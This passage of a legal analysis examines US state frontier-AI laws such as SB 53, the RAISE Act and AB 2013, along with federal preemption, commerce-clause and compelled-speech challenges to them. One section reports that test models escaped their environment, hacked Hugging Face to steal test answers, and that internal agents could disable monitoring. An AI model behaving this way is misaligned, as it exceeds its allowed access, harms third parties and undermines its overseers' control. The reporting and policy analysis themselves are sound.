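- The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting rules must be at least substantially equivalent to California's.
- A company that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates SB 53.

The RAISE Act has nearly the same provision, except that the company must send New York a copy of each federal incident report when it files the original. In the Texas company's case, one federal report could replace California's, and a copy could replace New York's. The federal government could remove much of the duplication in incident reporting without a new law from Congress if it published a suitable standard in a guidance document and the states then designated it.

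SB 53 also gives way wherever federal law preempts it, as any state law must.

### The summer's break-ins

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack to try to steal the answers to the test.

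The hack seems to be a prime example of what the frontier laws were about, yet SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold." OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

The definitions make Snow's conclusion understandable. A model had evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, but apparently nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion. That leaves only the provision on models that deceive their developers, which requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. One could argue that the exclusion did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, not deception. Snow's short answer doesn't show whether his office considered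 this argument.

A later disclosure looks closer to the law's definition. Boone reports that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI said in October it had found that AI agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a model did this deceptively and in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI would have had to report it to California within 15 days. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual summaries in 2027, but without identifying the companies.

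The summer's events made it much harder for the Justice Department to call catastrophic risk "purely speculative", as the leaked draft of Trump's order had done. But they also helped the department by showing that SB 53 could miss a serious incident, because a law that protects residents less is harder to defend against complaints about its burden.

The laws' sponsors evidently thought the laws were not enough. *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes how Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws in calling on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. They proposed an independently verified agreement among the companies instead of another state law.

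California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, misled the public about this, and learned only days later, from Hugging Face, that it had lost control. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

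A federal victory over SB 53 might achieve little. The California unfair competition and nuisance laws that Bonta chose apply to businesses of all kinds, and the White House's own framework would preserve generally applicable state consumer protection laws. A company that stopped filing reports under SB 53 could still face a lawsuit over a dangerous model, with far less guidance about what the state expected of it.

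New York continued preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Department of Financial Services had opened registration, and large developers had until January 1 to complete it.

### What federal officials said in 2026

In 2026, federal officials mostly criticized state frontier laws as a group, except in the letter from Evans and Langworthy. CSIS says the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and the White House's lobbying against Utah's bill early that year supports this.

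Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in June the White House was offering to support federal age verification and bills on children's online safety and digital replicas of people if Congress would block state AI laws. None of these measures would replace the safety frameworks or incident reports that California requires, so frontier developers could have ended up with fewer safety duties overall.

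That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different compromise. Their draft bill, which Law360 described, paired a three-year bar on state laws with federal duties on catastrophic risk, much the same subject as SB 53. The draft suggests that some supporters of preemption objected less to the duties than to states imposing them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

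After the attack on Hugging Face, the administration paid more attention to testing but did not support binding rules. In early August it asked AI companies to review a new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalized the voluntary framework that month but had not released it. The timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted the framework, since officials may have begun work on it earlier.

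California and New York can accept a federal document in place of their own incident-reporting rules only if it sets comparable reporting standards. A company could not propose a framework it was not allowed to show anyone, and a framework for testing models may not cover incident reports at all.

Trump showed no sign of changing his mind. In September he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). Gold thought the White House and its allies were by then isolated in insisting that AI development should accelerate without government ground rules. Attorney General Blanche also opposed new AI laws that month.

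According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), by November staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. If the administration wants federal testing to replace state oversight, those concerns will make it harder to persuade California and New York to rely on the results.

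## Transparency laws and the compelled-speech objection

Trump's order told the Commerce Department to list state laws that make AI companies publish or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment. Two California laws require disclosure. AB 2013 makes developers describe the data they used to train their models, and SB 942 makes large providers label AI-generated images, video and audio. xAI sued over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, eleven days before the Attorney General created the Task Force, and a federal appeals court is already considering whether the law violates the First Amendment.

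### What California makes developers disclose

Since January 1, 2026, a developer has had to post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website before it offers Californians a generative AI system or a substantial update to one. The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes in full. They cover:

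- where the data came from, meaning the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- what it contains, including the number and types of data points, and any personal information, aggregate consumer information or material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- what the developer did with it, including any cleaning, how it serves the system's purpose, and any use of synthetic (computer-generated) data;
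- when the developer collected it and first used it.

The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, even free ones, and has no exemption for small companies (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A student who fine-tunes an open model and puts it online for anyone to use could have to publish a summary of its training data. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal agencies. It sets no penalty, so California would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta used against OpenAI in November.

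The summaries disclose little so far. OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary also names only broad categories. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on a particular drawing would find a clue at best, since the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

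SB 942 was due to take effect on the same day as AB 2013, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed it to August 2, 2026. SB 942 applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, with the company's name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for checking whether a file came from their systems. Text is exempt. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. AB 853 also adds duties for large online platforms in January 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices in January 2028.

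SB 942 looks easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. The name of the program that made a file is about as factual as a disclosure can be. Users decide whether to add the visible label, and the detection tool is barely speech.

### How courts test a forced disclosure

A court first decides how strictly to review a disclosure law, and that choice often settles the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests, two of them named after Supreme Court cases:

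| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Hard to predict |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no unjustified or undue burden | The law survives |

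The most lenient test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer, who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that clients might still owe court costs. It reasoned that he had little First Amendment interest in withholding a plain fact about his own terms, and that clients might otherwise misunderstand the offer.

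In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law that required crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to post notices about state services, including abortion. The notices were factual, but the Court described abortion as "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that a true disclosure can still be too controversial for lenient review.

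Opponents of transparency laws have stronger support in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California. X, Elon Musk's social media company, had challenged a California law that made platforms report on how they moderate content. A lower court applied *Zauderer* and allowed the law. The appeals judges decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. They objected that California made platforms address hate speech, racism, misinformation and other contentious subjects using categories the state had chosen. They suggested, however, that a state could make a company publish the moderation policies it already has.

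In another case that year, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online services report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The court objected that businesses had to "opine on" harmful content, which is a matter of judgment.

It is hard to predict what judges will find controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made retailers warn customers about carrying cell phones in their pockets, even though experts disagreed about the danger of the radiation. Later panels rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more tolerant of disclosures about how a product works than of warnings that it is harmful. This fits most of the cases, but the cell phone warning is an exception.

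### xAI's three claims

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on January 16, puts trade secrets first. The company says it looks for high-quality data that competitors are not using, and that AB 2013 would give them "a roadmap" to its methods. It argues that this takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

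AB 2013 requires disclosure of "the sources or owners of the datasets", but only in a "high-level summary", so a company could reasonably read it as requiring either specific names or general descriptions. Suppose xAI had licensed a large archive of engineering manuals from a small publisher. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the description "licensed technical documents", but if xAI had to name the publisher, the competitor could contact it immediately.

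The law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI with part of this claim. In deciding whether a regulation is a taking, courts consider whether the owner could reasonably have expected the government to leave the property alone. A company that chose its data in 2023 could not have known that California would pass AB 2013 in 2024.

xAI's speech claim is that the law dictates what it must say and favors a viewpoint, which would require strict scrutiny. As evidence of the viewpoint, xAI cites a legislative analysis containing a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". It argues that California wants to influence Grok's answers by exposing the data used to build it. xAI also says consumers care how well a model performs and have little use for technical details about its datasets.

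xAI's third claim is that AB 2013 is vague. The company says the law does not make clear which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail is enough, so companies will publish more than they need to, to avoid violating it.

### Why Judge Bernal refused the injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California denied the motion on March 4, 2026. He found that xAI had the right to sue but had not shown it was likely to win any of the three claims, according to the policy group CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

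Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries help people compare AI models. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it. He traced the line about biases to the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and found nothing in the law's text meant to change models' outputs. On that reading, AB 2013 does not meet the order's other criterion, about altering truthful outputs.

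Bernal then applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*. He might have been inclined to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. He left open whether AB 2013 demands more than it needs to, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

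The ruling was a fairly weak win for California. Loring (2026) stressed that the court held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, without ruling that the law is constitutional.

The vagueness claim fared worse, as Bernal thought the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough, even though the list is not exhaustive. xAI had objected that the law does not define "dataset", but he noted that the company used the word easily throughout its complaint. He left some questions for later, including whether data used in "training" differs from data used in "development".

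Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The lack of specifics particularly weakens the trade-secret claim, because xAI can't easily prove that a summary would reveal a secret without describing the secret to the judge. But courts often accept such evidence under seal, so the company could have been more specific.

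### The appeal

xAI appealed on March 17, in case No. 26-1591. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company still wants strict scrutiny. In its September reply it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

xAI has also tried to narrow the lenient test. According to LawAI, the research institute where Sokhansanj and Arnold work, the company wants courts to use *Zauderer* only for disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or at most for speech that "proposes a commercial transaction". Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrower of these readings a minority position. The Supreme Court's own habit of using the test in deception cases gives it some support, and Bernal relied on that habit when he chose *Central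 Hudson*.

California replied in a July brief that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

Several groups filed briefs on California's side. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit known as LASST, compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label and pointed out that the law does not require developers to disclose datasets or source code. The comparison is good but incomplete, because an ingredient label does not name the suppliers, and their identity is closer to what xAI says it wants to protect. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a brief in favor of relaxed review for any law that helps accurate information about commercial products circulate.

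The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The question was fair because the list of topics is open-ended and California has not shown how much detail it would require. The court had not ruled by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused his proceedings until the appeal is over.

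It is unclear whether the United States filed a brief. CAIDP's list of organizations planning to file contains only supporters of California, and Popular AI's account of the appeal does not mention the federal government. Either way, a broad win for xAI could be awkward for the administration, because the First Amendment also limits federal disclosure rules. Companies could use xAI's arguments against any FCC disclosure standard that results from Trump's order, or against a bipartisan House bill, described by Sokhansanj and Arnold, that would have the FTC set rules on training data.

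The judges could avoid most of this by ruling that xAI has offered too little evidence for an injunction. Even if California wins, a Ninth Circuit ruling confirming that *Central Hudson* applies would give companies a stronger basis for suing over other disclosure laws, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out. Ben Rashkovich of LASST and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI would probably lose, but their groups support California in the case.

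### The climate ruling

On November 9, nine days before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that large companies must still report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment: that companies report indirect emissions from sources they do not own or control, and that they publish reports on the financial risks climate change poses to them.

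The results suggest a distinction between facts a company can measure and matters it has to estimate or judge. A company knows how much fuel it burns, but it has to partly guess its suppliers' emissions and predict its future losses from climate change. If the xAI judges follow the same distinction, AB 2013 should be fairly safe, because a developer knows, or could have recorded, what data it used. The judges will have to take the ruling seriously, since Ninth Circuit panels normally follow one another's published decisions.

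### Frontier developers' safety frameworks

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to disclose both facts and predictions, so a court might uphold some of their duties and block others, as one did with the climate laws. The duty to publish a new model's intended uses and restrictions is the easiest to defend because these are ordinary product information.

A safety framework is harder to classify. Much of it describes what the company already does, and *X Corp.* suggests that a state may require a company to publish its existing policies. The company also sets its own risk thresholds. But the state chose the subjects and defined "catastrophic risk". A developer that considers a rogue model science fiction would still have to explain publicly how it deals with the possibility. The platforms in *X Corp.* had much the same complaint, that they could choose their own policy on hate speech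 but had to discuss it in California's terms.

The published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments look the most vulnerable. They require a company to judge whether its model could contribute to a disaster, which makes them similar to the climate-risk and child-safety reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked. A challenger could also cite the leaked draft of Trump's order, which dismissed such risks, as evidence that the subject is controversial.

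California and New York would have a good argument that their laws differ from the child-safety reporting requirement. Those reports concerned content that people post and read online, so requiring them could have pushed services to remove lawful speech. A company's tests of whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent have much less to do with anyone's opinions. Even under strict scrutiny, few judges would deny that a state has a compelling interest in preventing an incident that kills more than 50 people. The states would have more trouble showing that companies need to publish their assessments rather than send them privately to a regulator.

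LawAI warned that xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* would call both frontier laws into question, along with common disclosure rules outside AI. A court could still uphold parts of the frontier laws under a stricter test. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten those laws less, according to Transformer.

### Reports that only an agency sees

The order's criterion covers laws that make companies "disclose or report", so it also applies to private filings, such as the incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks that frontier developers send to state offices.

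A private report has some advantages in court. The company does not have to criticize its own product in front of customers, and competitors do not see the report, which removes much of the trade-secret problem. Governments also routinely require businesses to submit tax returns, accident reports and other information, and a judge would hesitate to apply strict scrutiny to all of those requirements.

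LASST's brief relies heavily on *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report price information to a state agency. The court, as quoted in the brief, thought that tests designed for advertising fit poorly when companies write reports "out of legal obligation, not economic motivation". That reasoning would help California and New York defend their incident-reporting requirements. The ruling may not settle the question, however, because a request to put it on hold was pending in July 2026.

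Confidentiality is not a complete defense. The child-safety reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024 were also confidential, and companies had to give them to the attorney general only on request. In 2021, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities confidentially name their major donors to the attorney general. That case was about donors' freedom of association, which an incident report does not threaten, but it shows that a state can violate the First Amendment without publishing anything.

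Confidentiality also weakens the states' argument that the required reports are commercial speech. Bernal treated AB 2013 as commercial speech because its summaries inform customers, who would never see a report that stays in a state office. California would have to rely on *Stolfi* or find another reason to avoid strict scrutiny.

Incident reports still look safer from a compelled-speech challenge than published risk assessments, because they are mostly factual. A developer reporting that its model disabled monitoring software is describing an event, and has to give an opinion only when explaining why the incident qualifies for reporting.

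## The interstate commerce and preemption arguments

The first two grounds listed in Trump's order, interstate commerce and preemption, concern which government may regulate AI, whereas the First Amendment limits both federal and state governments. The commerce argument has support in case law but is hard to prove. The preemption argument has a more basic problem because Congress has passed very little legislation that a state AI law could conflict with.

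### The ban on favoring local companies

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this clause also limits the states "even when Congress has failed to legislate", a Supreme Court phrase quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law firm wrote that memo for an industry group nine days before Trump signed the order. The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine suits an administration that can't get a preemption bill through Congress, because claims under it don't require a federal statute.

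The dormant Commerce Clause mainly bars states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state competitors. If New York made frontier developers publish safety frameworks but exempted those headquartered in the state, a court would almost certainly strike the law down. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* found that none of the significant state AI laws treats in-state and out-of-state companies differently. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, put the same duties on a Denver software company as on one in Texas.

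The government could argue that the RAISE Act discriminates in practice, since New York has few frontier developers, if any, and out-of-state companies will bear nearly all the cost. A similar argument failed in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil refiners from running gas stations, and every refiner selling there came from another state, but the Supreme Court upheld the law. California's SB 53 is even less vulnerable to this argument, because several of the largest developers are based in California.

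### The cantaloupe test

A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be invalid. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona so that buyers would know where they came from. The company already packed them 31 miles away in California, and a new plant would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that such a law is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its supposed local benefits.

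Challengers rarely win under *Pike*. They do best against laws on transportation and national sports leagues, where the need for one rule is easy to see, according to *Dormant Commerce Clause*, an article about state antitrust laws. For example, in 1959, before *Pike*, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that trucks must have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not lawfully drive through both states without changing them.

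The frontier-model laws conflict with each other far less than the mudguard laws did. A developer that must report one incident to both California and New York can send them the same facts. Courts also respect the local benefit at stake, which is safety. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that the Court in *Pike* distinguished the cantaloupe order from safety laws, which states have long passed.

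Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, made the leading argument on the other side in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. As Bullock describes it, the firm thinks that laws like the RAISE Act promise safety benefits they are unlikely to deliver. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislators have already made it. Most judges would probably agree with him. But a judge who applies *Pike* has to assess the law's benefits, and challengers can cite California's conclusion that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

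A discrimination law has a more obvious local benefit because it protects residents who apply for jobs, loans and housing. Colorado's 2024 act imposed a fairly heavy burden by requiring yearly impact assessments and a risk program. However, the job and GDP losses that Representatives Evans and Langworthy cited were to Colorado's own economy. Those losses are good reasons for Coloradans to change their law, as they did, but they are little evidence of harm to trade between states, which is what *Pike* protects.

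### The pork case

The argument against state laws that affect business in other states became much weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by farm groups in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The groups had challenged a California ban on selling pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns to comply with a law passed by California voters.

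The producers proposed what the Supreme Court called an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected it. The older cases the producers relied on involved states trying to favor their own businesses or consumers, which California was not doing.

The ruling for California defeats the simplest version of the federal complaint. Evans and Langworthy objected that the RAISE Act makes New York a national regulator, but California's law regulated pig farming nationally in much the same sense, and the court rejected the challenge to it.

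Challengers can still make the narrower argument that a state may not directly regulate a transaction entirely outside its borders. In 2025 a federal appeals court applied this principle against a Minnesota limit on generic drug prices because the limit covered sales between companies in other states. xAI relies on the same principle in its example of a Colorado resident at an out-of-state clinic, where the 2024 act might have applied to a decision made outside Colorado.

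SB 53 has a similar weakness because its text contains no territorial limit. But a court could easily read one into the law, and California is unlikely to sue a developer that has never done business there.

*Ross* settled much less about the *Pike* balancing test. Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) explains that three justices, short of a majority, doubted whether judges should ever weigh a law's burdens in other states against its benefits at home. Six justices would have kept the test.

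The breakdown of the votes is a little more encouraging for the government. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The producers lost anyway because one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, thought a judge had no way to compare farmers' costs with the moral value of treating pigs better. The government might therefore do well against a law with purely financial benefits, but a law meant to prevent mass deaths or racial discrimination is a poor candidate for this argument.

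### Why AI might not be like pork

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* that AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than older goods such as pencils and pork bellies did.

This argument is strongest for rules about training. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer trains one model at enormous expense, usually before it knows who will use it or where. Any rule on how it trains the model therefore affects every user in the country. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) says companies generally can't create fifty versions of the same foundation model, so the strictest large state sets the national rule, which it calls the "Sacramento effect".

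Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* gives the usual reply that online companies can now adapt their products to each state. In *Pataki*, a federal judge struck down New York's restrictions on online adult content because publishers couldn't tell who was in New York. By 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, websites had location and identity checks. Ropes & Gray likewise thought companies might find it easier to restrict an AI model by location than ordinary web content.

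This reply works well for a discrimination law, because a company that sells hiring software could provide an appeals process or an extra notice only to applicants in Colorado. It works badly for a rule about training, because the model has already been trained by the time a user's location matters.

But SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to write down its safety practices, follow them and report incidents. They don't require it to train its model differently, and it can write one set of documents for the whole country. The pork producers also argued that they could not easily separate their products, because packers cut up each pig and sell the parts in many states. The argument about training would be much stronger against a state that dictated a model's design, for example by requiring developers to remove certain data before training, and stronger still if another state required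 them to keep that data.

### The evidence of cost

The government can't win under *Pike* with general claims about innovation or competition with China. According to the Harvard essay, these cases will probably depend on concrete evidence that a law is infeasible to follow or excessively burdensome.

In the pork case, the producers alleged that California's rule would raise the cost of a pig by about 9%. As a rough comparison, a 9% increase for a frontier developer that spends $500 million a year would be about $45 million. A safety framework, a report on each new model and a quarterly risk summary are unlikely to cost nearly that much, particularly because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards before the states required them.

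The government would also have to show harm to the interstate market, and not only to a company's profits. Useful evidence might include:

- a release that a company delayed or canceled nationwide because of one state's rule;
- an engineering estimate showing that the company had to change the model for everyone;
- two states' requirements that a company cannot satisfy at the same time;
- smaller developers that stopped selling across state lines because of the cost.

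Most of this evidence is in the companies' own files, so a government lawyer would need their help or a court order to get it. OpenAI may be reluctant to help, since it has asked California for a stricter law. A start-up might be more willing to testify, but the frontier laws put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Three kinds of preemption

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Federal law can displace a state law in three ways.

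**Express preemption** is the clearest kind, because Congress writes it into a statute. Baker Botts cites airlines, where Congress barred states from regulating prices, routes and services. Congress also largely prevented states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. No federal statute expressly preempts state regulation of AI models in general.

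**Field preemption** applies when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules. For example, a state may not set its own radiation safety standards for a nuclear reactor, even if a company could meet both the state and federal standards. The claim would be hard to make for AI, since Trump's order calls on Congress to create a national standard that does not yet exist.

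**Conflict preemption** applies when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Ropes & Gray thought the administration would most likely make the second argument. A judge would still have to find that purpose in a federal statute, and Trump's policy of "global AI dominance" doesn't qualify because Congress never adopted it.

### Why the order can't do this alone

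The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. It does not mention the President's policies, and an agency's rule has that priority only if Congress authorized the rule.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not override Texas's procedural rules without authority from Congress. He had instructed state courts to follow an international court's ruling on the rights of foreign prisoners. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid because it might interfere with federal officials' enforcement priorities.

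Congress does not appear to have given Trump that authority on AI, and it twice declined to block state AI laws in 2025. Ropes & Gray suggested that these refusals may show Congress did not intend to block the states. They are only modest evidence, since a bill can fail for many reasons, but they make it harder to argue that an older statute already implicitly blocks state AI laws.

### The federal laws proposed as a basis

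The administration has looked mainly to communications law. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC override a state rule that prohibits a company from providing a telecommunications service, or has that effect. For example, if a city refused every permit for laying cable, the FCC could override the refusal.

In an inquiry separate from the proceeding Trump ordered, the FCC asked whether state limits on AI were "effectively prohibiting" wireline telecommunications services, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The states replied that none of the AI laws they described was "remotely related" to limiting who can enter or operate in telecommunications, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*.

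The states are right about nearly all the laws in this dispute. OpenAI doesn't provide a telecommunications service by selling access to a model, and filing an incident report with California doesn't stop anyone from providing one. A phone company might conceivably show that a state's AI rule stopped it from routing calls. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* adds that the FCC had never claimed any authority over AI. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who called the attempt to use the Communications Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

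The FCC also lost a related case in 2016, when a federal appeals court overturned its attempt to preempt Tennessee and North Carolina laws that restricted city-owned broadband (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *What's Next for State AI Regulation*). Since then, the Supreme Court has stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes and has required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic and political importance.

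Another proposed basis for preemption is section 5 of the FTC Act, on the theory that a state can't require a company to deceive its customers. The FTC accepts that the act doesn't expressly preempt state law. Arnold & Porter thought the agency might fall back on the obstacle argument, that a state law makes undisclosed changes to outputs more likely even if it doesn't require them. But states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside section 5 for decades, often in cooperation with the FTC. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used its deception power to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

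The Defense Production Act is a third possibility for frontier models. Under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department tried to use the act's information-gathering provision to require developers to report to the government. Bullock mentions the act because the FCC has no comparable power. Even if Commerce revived the requirement, it would not obviously conflict with a state reporting requirement.

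Title VII might be the best existing basis for challenging a state law on AI in hiring, although the order doesn't mention it. Title VII preserves state employment discrimination laws, except those that require or permit something it prohibits. A state law that forced employers to choose applicants by race would fall under that exception. The government would have to show that the law does this, which was also the weakest part of its argument that Colorado's act compelled discrimination.

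### Whether the government may sue

The United States may sue a state in federal court, even though states are generally immune from suits by private parties. That immunity is why xAI sued Colorado's attorney general rather than Colorado itself. Ropes & Gray lists recent federal suits against Texas and Iowa over immigration laws and against Missouri over a law declaring federal gun regulations invalid.

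In those cases the government could name the federal law that the state was obstructing. Like any plaintiff, it must show an injury, and interference with its laws usually qualifies. Ropes & Gray expected judges to examine the claimed injury more closely in AI cases because the order concedes that no national standard exists.

To support its authority to sue in commerce cases, the government can cite an 1895 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a national rail strike, partly because the government may act to remove obstructions to interstate commerce. It is unclear whether that reasoning extends to a suit against a state over a paperwork requirement. In 2021 the Court agreed to consider whether the Justice Department could sue Texas over its abortion law, then dismissed the case without deciding the question. Klapper and colleagues had similar doubts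 about the department's authority to bring some suits against states over AI.

The department can avoid much of this by supporting a company's lawsuit, as it did in Colorado. It has two ways of doing so, intervention and a statement of interest:

| | Direct lawsuit | Intervention | Statement of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's position | Plaintiff | A party alongside the company | Not a party |
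| What it can argue | Any claim it has authority to bring | Its own claims, within limits set by statute and the judge | Its view of the existing claims |
| Must show its own injury | Yes | If it wants something the company does not, or carries on alone | No |
| Can appeal | Yes | Yes, but alone only if it shows its own injury | No |

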